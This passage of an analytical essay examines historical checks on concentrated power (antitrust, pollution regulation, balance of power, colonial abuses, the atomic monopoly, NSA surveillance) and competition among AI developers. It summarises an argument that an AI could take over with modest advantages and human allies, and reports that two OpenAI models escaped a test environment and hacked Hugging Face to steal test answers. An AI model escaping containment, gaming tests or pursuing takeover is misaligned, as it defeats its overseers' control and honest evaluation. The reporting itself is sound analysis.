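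The government wanted to separate Western Electric from Bell and split it into three companies, but failed. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, attribute this to the Department of Defense, which lobbied hard against a break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence. The Department of Justice settled for milder terms in 1956. Bell had to let others use all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of any business other than telecommunications.

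This settlement is unusually useful for research because it opened up Bell's technology without changing the structure of the telephone industry. The researchers used patent citations to measure its effect. Patents normally cite the earlier patents they build on, so if free access helped other inventors, citations to Bell's patents should have risen. But they might have risen anyway, because electronics was booming in the 1950s. In the published version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) therefore compared Bell's patents with similar patents that belonged to other companies and were unaffected by the settlement.

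Other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17 percent over the first five years, or about 1,000 more citations than the patents would otherwise have received. Citations rose by 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, established companies. This is roughly what one would expect if large companies had already been able to negotiate licences and small ones had not. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said the lawsuit had helped start the commercial semiconductor industry.

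In telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about, the researchers found no increase. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. An inventor could now use Bell's patents to build a telephone, but he still had no customers. In terms of the five conditions for a check, the settlement gave people access to the technology but no alternative to Bell.

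Citations are only a rough measure of innovation, since a frequently cited patent isn't necessarily worth much. But the comparison between industries is hard to dismiss, because Bell's patents became free in all of them on the same day. The success was also an odd one, because a remedy aimed at the telephone monopoly greatly helped people who wanted to make computers and radios but did little for telephone customers. Those customers had to wait until 1968 for regulators to make Bell connect other companies' equipment, and until 1984 for the break-up that the government had first asked for thirty-five years earlier.

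### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, was responsible for two of the most harmful products of the twentieth century. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. A few years later he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe coolant for refrigerators. Lead from exhaust fumes damaged children's brains, and CFCs depleted the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In both cases most of the harm fell on people who had no say, including many who never owned a car or a refrigerator.

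Doctors warned about leaded gasoline almost at once. In October 1924 five workers died, some of them after becoming delirious, from making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. At a conference the following year, public health experts warned that fumes from millions of cars would slowly poison people in the streets. The manufacturer suspended sales, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. The industry paid for most of it. For about forty years the leading authority on the subject, a scientist whose laboratory depended on the companies that made and sold lead additives, maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless.

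In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had encountered lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, argued that modern people carried far more lead than was natural. US regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in 1973 and banned it for road vehicles in 1996, seventy-one years after the 1925 conference on leaded petrol. Most European countries had stopped selling leaded petrol by 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

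Governments restricted CFCs much faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would break down ozone. The United States banned the chemicals from most aerosol sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. They soon tightened the agreement, and by 1996, twenty-two years after the first warning, the rich countries had ended nearly all production.

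Several differences help explain the gap, and the most important is probably who did the research. University and government scientists studied CFCs and published what they found, so the producers could dispute the results but not suppress them. Most of the evidence on lead and on DuPont's PFOA came from the companies that stood to lose from it.

The two groups of companies also had different amounts at stake. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, but CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. The Ethyl Corporation existed to sell lead additives. Ethanol also prevented engine knocking, but anyone with a still could make it. The lead industry's position finally weakened in the 1970s, when carmakers turned against lead because it ruined the catalytic converters they needed to meet new pollution limits. General Motors had owned half of Ethyl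 until 1962, so it would have had interests on both sides if this conflict had arisen a few years earlier.

Measuring from the first warning makes the treatment of CFCs look better than it does when measured from the date the product went on sale. By the second measure, lead lasted about seventy-three years in the United States and CFCs about sixty-five. Regulators reacted quickly once they knew about the threat to the ozone layer, but for more than four decades nobody knew. People knew from the beginning that lead was dangerous, but this made little difference.

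The EU's European Environment Agency examined both products in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection of case studies (2001 and 2013). The collection shows in detail how authorities ignore warnings, but it can't show how often they do so. For the first volume, the editors chose products and activities that people had regarded as safe but that turned out to be harmful. They asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which governments restricted something harmless, but judged none of the suggestions suitable. The second volume reviewed 88 supposed false alarms and accepted only four as genuine false alarms. This suggests that unnecessary bans are rarer than critics of regulation believe. But neither volume counts the warnings that authorities heeded in time, which are the cases where accountability worked best.

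### Google and Meta

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search. Google handled nearly 90 percent of American searches, and in 2021 it paid companies such as Apple $26.3 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. People can change the default, but most don't. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these agreements broke the law. He found that the agreements had kept rivals from getting the users and data needed to improve, and that Google could raise the price of some advertisements without worrying about losing advertisers. He thought artificial intelligence might transform search one day, but not soon.

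A year later Mehta had changed his mind about AI. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused both requests. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, because companies such as OpenAI had more money and better technology to challenge Google than any traditional search company had had in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He did require Google to give up exclusive agreements, including those for its own AI app, and to share some search data with competitors.

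Mehta left Google whole while it still had about nine-tenths of the traditional search market, relying on rivals who might take it later, whereas the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil after rivals had already taken about a third of the market. He acknowledged that he had to predict the future, which judges are not especially good at. His caution is understandable, since a forced sale is hard to undo and the AI companies were growing very quickly. If he is wrong, though, Google will have kept the benefit of the illegal agreements for several more years. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government appealed in February, leaving a higher court to decide whether he had done too much or too little.

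In the other case, the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to avoid competing with them. By the time Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025, people were using social media differently. Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent much of the rest on videos that software had picked for them, as they did on TikTok and YouTube. When one of these services became unavailable, as TikTok did in India, many users moved to the others. Boasberg concluded that the services all competed, and that Meta therefore had no monopoly.

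The Commission had to prove that Meta was a monopolist in 2025, so the ruling doesn't establish whether Facebook's users were worse off in, say, 2016, when TikTok did not yet exist in the United States. AI mattered less here than in the Google case. It helped make the services more alike by choosing what people saw, but competition from video apps decided the case. The Commission appealed in January 2026.

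Chesterman thinks that technology companies have outmatched the government's lawyers, and notes that cases against Apple and Amazon continue. He argues that China is the only major power to have broken up its technology companies, in a campaign between 2020 and 2023 that cost their shareholders trillions of dollars. Chinese officials could act quickly because no independent court was likely to stop them, so it is unclear who would restrain the officials themselves.

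### How the cases fare on the three tests

| Case | What acted | Time taken | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Price competition; factory inspectors | About 60 years to an enforceable law | Buyers of cloth, later women and children in mills |
| Standard Oil | New rivals, then a court | 33 years from its peak to the break-up | Rival refiners, buyers of fuel oil, shareholders |
| Bell patents | A legal settlement | 7 years from the lawsuit | Inventors outside telecommunications |
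| Leaded petrol (US) | Regulators | 71 years from the 1925 warnings | Children born after the lead had gone |
| CFCs (rich countries) | A treaty | 22 years from the first warning | Nearly everyone |
| Google search | A court | 5 years from lawsuit to remedy | Perhaps rival search and AI companies |
| Meta | Competition from TikTok and YouTube | 13 years from buying Instagram to the ruling | Users, to the extent that they wanted video |

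The record is fairly good on the first test, whether a check acted at all. Only the handloom weavers were helped by neither accountability nor competition, though the Meta case is debatable because a rival may have restrained the company when the Commission could not.

The record on timing is much worse. Governments acted on CFCs before most of the possible damage had happened. In the other cases, restraint came after years of harm, much of it permanent. A ban on lead, for example, does nothing for an adult who breathed it as a child. Still, none of these companies put itself beyond challenge. This was partly luck, because some of the competition came from events that no regulator could have ordered. Standard Oil lost ground because prospectors found oil where it had no pipelines, and a court found that Meta was not a monopoly partly because a Chinese company had created TikTok.

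The third test is whom the checks protected. Competition consistently did most for buyers who could go elsewhere, such as cloth merchants and factories that burned fuel oil. It did nothing for people who breathed exhaust fumes, and it made things worse for the weavers, because having so many rivals put their employers under pressure to cut costs. Those people needed a law, and they got one only when someone more powerful took an interest, such as a future earl or a car industry that wanted its catalytic converters to work.

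## Were states with new weapons and new means of surveillance held back?

The Supreme Court could break up Standard Oil because the company had to obey American law. No court can compel a great power in this way, so the people a great power threatens have to rely on other states or on its domestic opponents.

Many political scientists have thought that other states would usually hold a powerful state back. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others build up their armies, copy its methods and ally against it. Most of the evidence comes from Europe since about 1500. Coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, and no state has ruled the whole continent for long.

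### Eight tests outside Europe

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines whether the theory holds elsewhere, using eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome, ancient India and the Chinese kingdoms that Qin had conquered by 221 BCE, and together they show no general tendency towards balance.

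The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), defines hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and asks how much of a region a single state controlled in this way. Rome therefore counts as dominant although it never controlled the Parthians. The book also asks whether other states tried to prevent hegemony. An alliance counted as balancing only if it aimed to check the strongest state, so a king who joined the strongest state against a local enemy was doing the opposite. Failed attempts at balancing could still support the theory, even though the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

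Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Stopping an aggressor helps every threatened state, including those that don't fight. Suppose four states face an aggressor and any three of them could defeat it. All four want it defeated, but each would rather leave the fighting to the other three, and if two of them stay out, the aggressor wins. States may also disagree about which of their neighbours is the real danger. An aggressor can make this worse by offering one state a share of another's land, or by bribing a state's ministers. And if a king wants to copy the aggressor's reforms, his own nobles may stand to lose from them.

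Wohlforth and his co-authors concluded that hegemony is likely when the leading state can govern what it conquers, so that each conquest provides resources for the next, and no new great power enters from outside. Europe avoided hegemony partly because Russia and later the United States joined its wars.

Vitalik Buterin's observation that no empire has taken over all the others is true of the world as a whole, but these findings show that within a region one state has often subdued nearly all its rivals. The second condition is also more worrying now than it was for Napoleon's enemies, because every state already belongs to the same system and no outside power is left to help, as Russia did then.

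Eight chosen cases are enough to refute a universal law, but not to establish how often balancing works. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, defend a narrower version of the theory. In five centuries of alliances, they found that states often combined against the strongest land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. The more the sea power dominated, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were, and the more states allied with it. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want territory from other great powers. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and judged that together they provide strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

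Even a successful balance of power may protect only the states that take part in it. Great powers sometimes kept their relative positions by compensating each other with land taken from other states. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in three stages. None gained a decisive advantage over the others, but Poland ceased to exist as an independent state for over a century.

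### Europe's guns and everybody else

While Europe's states kept one another from dominating the continent, they were conquering people elsewhere. The economic historian Philip Hoffman writes in History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914. This would have been hard to predict, since the Chinese invented gunpowder weapons and people in Asia and the Middle East used them expertly.

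Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that competition alone can't explain the Europeans' lead, because other regions had wars too. Europe's wars had the form of a winner-take-all tournament. In his model, two rulers fight over a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. To compete at all, each has to pay a fixed cost b for things like a navy and a tax system. Each then decides how much more to spend, and his chance of winning is his share of the total military effort. If a unit of effort costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂, the second can expect a profit of

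$$P\left(\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2 - b$$

Suppose two equally efficient rulers can compete for a prize worth 100, and competing has a fixed cost of 10 each. If each spends another 25 and wins half the time, each expects to make 15. Both therefore compete, and their combined spending of 50 goes into ships, guns and drill, which improve with use. But if the second ruler has to pay three times as much for the same effort, he expects to lose 3.75 by competing. He stays out, and the first ruler then has little reason to improve his guns.

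Hoffman's model helps explain why China fell behind. China usually had no equal among its neighbours, and early guns were not much use against its most dangerous enemies, who were nomads on horseback. Japan's rulers adopted firearms quickly during a century of civil war, but their interest faded after one family won control of the country around 1600. If Hoffman is right, rivalry protected European states from one another but also made them far more dangerous to everyone else.

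A few non-European powers held the Europeans off by acquiring the same weapons. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought rifles and artillery from rival European suppliers and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. The European powers had recognized this risk, and at a conference in Brussels in 1890 they agreed to restrict sales of modern firearms across much of Africa, officially to suppress the slave trade. Although they were competing for African land, they could still agree to keep Africans from buying the weapons they needed to resist.

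### Cortés and his allies

In *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020), who forecasts the development of AI, uses three conquests to argue that someone could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs, Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that let Portugal dominate trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology and more experience of conquest and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI system might likewise take over with modest advantages and human allies.

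Critics replied that the conquests owed much to smallpox. It reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec emperor and many of his commanders before the final siege. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro came, leaving two of his sons to fight a civil war. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its strength would have been far stronger than the invaders. He added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests. But Albuquerque is a weaker example than the other two, because holding ports is much easier than governing an empire.

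The essay's own figures suggest that allies mattered at least as much as disease. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. These allies had their own reasons to fight. Many came from Tlaxcala, a city the Aztecs had long been trying to subdue.

From the Tlaxcalans' point of view this was balancing, because they joined a newcomer to bring down the state that threatened them most. They won, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. More generally, Kaufman and colleagues write that states that combine against an old hegemon may clear the way for a new one, especially if the newcomer seems too distant to be the main danger. The Tlaxcalans had met the Spanish only in 1519, so they could hardly have known what kind of power they were helping.

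### The Congo Free State

Three and a half centuries later, European powers were again dividing up other people's land. In 1885 they and the United States recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the personal ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa more than seventy times the size of Belgium. Rivalry among the larger powers helped him get it, because each preferred to see a minor king there rather than a competitor. He answered to no parliament for what he did there.

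The invention of the air-filled tyre soon made wild rubber very valuable. Leopold's officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect it, and often held their wives hostage until they brought in enough. Soldiers with modern rifles killed people in villages that refused. Officers wanted proof that their men had not wasted bullets, so the soldiers cut off the hands of the dead, and sometimes of the living. Nobody took a full census before the 1920s, and estimates of how far the population fell range from about one million to more than ten million.

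In 1890 George Washington Williams, a Black American historian who had travelled up the Congo River, published an open letter to King Leopold II of Belgium about forced labour and killings there. Missionaries made similar reports over the next decade. Leopold denied them, and he subsidised newspapers and journalists in several countries.

Around 1900, Edmund Morel, a clerk at the Liverpool shipping line that carried the Congo's cargo, noticed that its ships reached Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back with soldiers, guns and ammunition. They took back very little that could have paid for the rubber, so he concluded that the Congolese were being forced to work. Leopold controlled who could travel in the Congo, but he did not control the shipping records in Europe and had not thought to hide this evidence. DuPont, by contrast, controlled almost all the evidence that could have exposed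 it.

Morel resigned and campaigned full-time. In 1903 the House of Commons took up the matter, and the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, to investigate. He travelled through the rubber districts for months, recording witnesses' accounts, and the government published his report in 1904. Leopold appointed his own commission to answer the report, but it largely confirmed Casement's findings. In 1908 the Belgian parliament took the Congo away from the king.

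Belgium's takeover came less than five years after Casement's report but eighteen years after Williams's letter. Leopold profited from it, as Belgium took on the colony's debts and agreed to pay him 50 million francs in recognition of his sacrifices. He had the Free State's records burned before he handed it over. The worst violence declined under Belgian rule, but forced labour continued. Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the reformers, since collectors had used up many of the wild vines and plantations in Asia would soon supply cheaper rubber.

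Rivalry over trade contributed to the outcome. Leopold had promised free trade in the Congo but kept the trade for himself, so the British merchants he shut out had a commercial reason to support Morel. France had no such reason to object, and ran its neighbouring colony on much the same system.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the most destructive weapons yet made, and it did not use them to rule the world. People often cite this as evidence that a country can hold a decisive technology without exploiting it. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how much power the monopoly gave the United States.

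| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bombs in stock | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |

The United States could have done even less at short notice than these numbers suggest. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) reports that in 1948 the bombs were all still in pieces, and thirty-nine men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about thirty aircraft could drop them. Those aircraft could not have flown from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so an attack would have depended on foreign bases, above all in Britain.

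A shortage of bombs is therefore a good explanation for why the United States held back in the early years. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. The Soviet army was thus an unusual check on the United States, because it threatened America's allies rather than America itself.

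The shortage of bombs does not explain why the United States still held back in 1950, when it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five. That August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace. The administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended a general who had said he was ready to attack. If only a lack of bombs had held the government back, it would presumably have become more interested in starting a war as its stockpile grew.

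President Truman seems to have had moral objections too. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki he reserved the decision to use the bomb for the president, and in 1948 he told advisers that it was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. American voters also wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million two years later. Leaders would have struggled to persuade the same voters to support a new war and then the occupation of the Soviet Union, the largest country on Earth.

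American attempts to exploit the atomic monopoly without fighting mostly failed. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, had hoped that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but they became, if anything, more stubborn. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning. The bombers were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted another ten months. However, Stalin avoided shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city, so the threat may have had some effect.

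The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. A month or two earlier, the CIA had given 1953 as the most likely date. Spies inside the American project had supplied the design, which most historians think saved Soviet scientists a year or two. One of the spies, the physicist Theodore Hall, said much later that he had thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. The technology spread partly because a worker disagreed with his employer about who should have it.

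Military weakness mattered most before 1949, but domestic politics and moral doubt are needed to explain American restraint in 1950. If those doubts were decisive, the restraint depended on Truman and American voters in particular, and we can infer little from it about what Stalin would have done with the same four-year nuclear monopoly.

While it alone had nuclear weapons, the United States also behaved very differently towards people who could not retaliate. It dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which could not respond in kind, and killed at least 100,000 people. In 1946 it moved the 167 inhabitants of Bikini, a Pacific atoll, so that it could test more bombs there. They agreed to leave, believing they would soon return, but they were in no position to refuse, and fallout still makes the atoll unsafe to live on permanently. The Soviet Union tested its bombs in Kazakhstan and exposed villagers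 there to fallout. Each superpower could deter the other from attacking it, but neither protected the people living near its rival's test sites.

### Telegrams and telephone records

In August 1945, US Army intelligence officers asked the three main American companies that carried international telegrams to keep handing over copies, as they had under wartime censorship. The companies' lawyers doubted that this was legal in peacetime. The executives went ahead after officials assured them that the government would protect them from prosecution. The arrangement, later called Project SHAMROCK, lasted thirty years. From 1952 it was run by the new National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government.

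At first clerks sorted the telegrams by hand. In the 1960s the companies began supplying some on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search for names by computer. Towards the end its analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month. In a related programme they looked for messages to, from or about people on a watch list, including Martin Luther King and other critics of the Vietnam War.

Senders did not know that their telegrams were being collected, and switching telegraph companies would not have protected them, because all three took part. The rivalry with the Soviet Union did not protect them either, since it gave officials their main reason for collecting the telegrams.

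Congress eventually provided the check. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and a month later the Senate set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church. The Secretary of Defense ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, as investigators were getting close to it. Church then described it publicly over the Ford administration's objections. Documents released in 2013 showed that Church himself had been on the watch list.

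Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act normally required the government to get a warrant from a special court that met in secret before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The court could question the agencies and refuse their requests, but it heard only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected eleven of roughly 34,000 applications. The court's defenders point out that officials often revised weak applications to avoid a refusal. In one three-month period in 2013, the court required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications it received.

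After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA, without the court's approval, to intercept some Americans' international calls and to collect records of who had telephoned whom. The *New York Times* revealed the interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Congress legalised much of the interception in 2008 and protected the telephone companies from lawsuits. The court had meanwhile approved the collection of call records, under an interpretation of the law that it kept secret.

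Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of documents in June 2013. One was a court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. Three months earlier, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Some senators on the committee knew this was false, but secrecy rules prevented them from telling the public. An official oversight board later found no case in which the call records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, about fourteen years after it began.

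The bulk collection of call records was stopped sooner than SHAMROCK, which ran for thirty years, but the law of 1978 had little to do with the difference. In both cases the overseers acted after someone revealed the programme, and Snowden had to flee to Russia after doing so. The law did give courts a standard for judging the programme once it was public, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection of everybody's call records.

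Competition also had some effect once people knew about the NSA's surveillance. Foreign customers could leave American technology companies, which gave the companies a reason to resist the NSA that the telegraph firms had never had. Google encrypted the traffic between its data centres, and Apple and WhatsApp extended encryption to hundreds of millions of users. These changes gave customers abroad protection from bulk interception that no American law had given them. Congress's 2015 reforms mainly concerned Americans' telephone records, and the NSA could still target foreigners overseas without an individual warrant.

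### Free rivals and totalitarian states

American surveillance operated in a country with elections, courts and independent newspapers. *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers governments that have abolished all three. A totalitarian state tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives, so almost nobody inside it can check its power. Caplan argues that such states have still been unstable, and that the existence of free countries elsewhere is one of the main reasons.

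People in totalitarian states can compare their lives with those in free countries. Soviet citizens who saw Western shops or goods had reason to doubt their leaders' claim that socialism had made them prosperous. These doubts mattered most among officials. Caplan thinks totalitarian states are most vulnerable when a leader dies, because the next one may believe in the system less firmly. Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's terror, and Gorbachev eventually gave up much of the party's power. A leader who knows that rival countries are richer and better armed also has a practical reason to try reform. A totalitarian state with no rivals would lack that reason and could stay poor for centuries.

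Caplan regards world government as the greatest danger, even if it starts out democratic, because if it later turned totalitarian, there would be no free country outside it. He also worries about technologies that would strengthen a regime from within. Better surveillance would make dissent easier to detect, and dictators who lived longer would postpone the problem of succession. He guesses there is about a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He considers this much less likely if the number of independent countries does not fall.

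The collapse of communism in Europe fits his argument, but the Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years, and Gorbachev's reforms came too late for the millions who died under Stalin. Soviet rulers could also use foreign rivalry to justify repression, by presenting critics as foreign agents. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany after only twelve years, but Stalin's army did most of the fighting.

Seeing life in a free country may even make people more content with a dictatorship. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in reception and surveys from the late 1980s to estimate the effect of watching. They found that Western television made East Germans more satisfied with their government, apparently because people watched it mainly for entertainment.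 This is evidence against the simplest version of Caplan's argument, in which comparing their lives with those in free countries turns ordinary people against the regime. It is weaker evidence about officials, whose loss of faith matters more in his account.

North Korea is a harder case for him. It has survived since 1948 beside a South Korea that became free and far richer, and its rulers have twice passed power from father to son without loosening their control. The government punishes people for watching South Korean films, which suggests it takes the comparison with the South seriously. It also has the support of China, which would rather border North Korea than a united Korea allied with the United States.

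## Do rival AI developers restrain one another or push one another into risk?

Rivalry protected European states from one another and made them more dangerous to everyone else. Competition between AI developers could likewise protect their customers while pushing the developers to take risks with other people's safety. The strength of each effect depends on how close the competitors are.

### How close the competitors are

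Few companies compete at the top, and a lead doesn't last long. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), writes that a developer earns back much of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and reduce its profit margins.

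Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on a public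 test's questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly measure the gap between China and the United States. The actual gap would be smaller if Chinese developers were keeping their best models private, and larger if American developers were.

American developers keep some models private. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nobody outside a company can compare such a private model with a competitor's, and none of the measured lags include it.

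Competition is also weak among the suppliers that every developer depends on. Nvidia, TSMC and three cloud companies dominate the supply of chips and computing power, and the cloud companies have invested in the developers. Google builds its own models, but it also owns a stake in its rival Anthropic and rents computers to it, so Google earns money whichever of the two wins a customer.

### What customers gain and outsiders do not

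Competition among AI developers protects customers from high prices. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Interconnects describes a market in which people still pay for the most intelligent model, but the cost of a given task falls steeply once an open model can do it. Competition therefore holds down prices most for abilities that were new a few months ago.

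Open models also make it harder for developers to lock in their customers. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published on 24 July, argues that an organisation with an open model can keep its own data, adapt the model and run it wherever it likes. The signatories ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so they had a commercial interest in the request. But Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, soon signed too, and the letter had more than 270 signatory organisations by 3 August.

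Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to Willison (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. He was worried about authoritarian governments overtaking the United States and about people using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve models. Distillation helps followers catch up, so a crackdown would probably widen the leaders' advantage.

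Exclusive access is the hardest advantage to keep. In early summer 2026, the Trump administration's restrictions led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, argued that it was already too late to keep powerful hacking tools in trusted hands, because free open models had nearly caught up. But even if open models lag by only six months, a government that has a hacking tool first could copy many other people's secrets in that time.

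Outsiders benefit much less from competition, because low prices also help customers who want to attack them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Its predecessor refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks in a safety evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if the predecessor had refused them, anyone who downloaded it could have tried to train the refusals away.

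Competition can help a customer get around a supplier's ethical objections. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes, the Pentagon could look for another supplier. Competition also does not restrain hidden uses, such as a developer using an unreleased model to read a competitor's files.

### Racing to the precipice

Closer rivals might also take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

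A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

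$$\frac{s \times e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e \times n}$$

If that comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

With two teams, and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety by another percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by one point, which is worth half a point to the team, but the added risk would cancel that gain. The chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. When there are five, each team expects to win only one time in five, so it has less to lose from being careless, and cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

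If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. With enmity of 1, a team that is ahead by 0.3 can afford safety of 0.3, because the second team could overtake it only by giving up safety altogether and causing a certain disaster. If the lead is small, the leader has to cut nearly everything. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
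|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everybody knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
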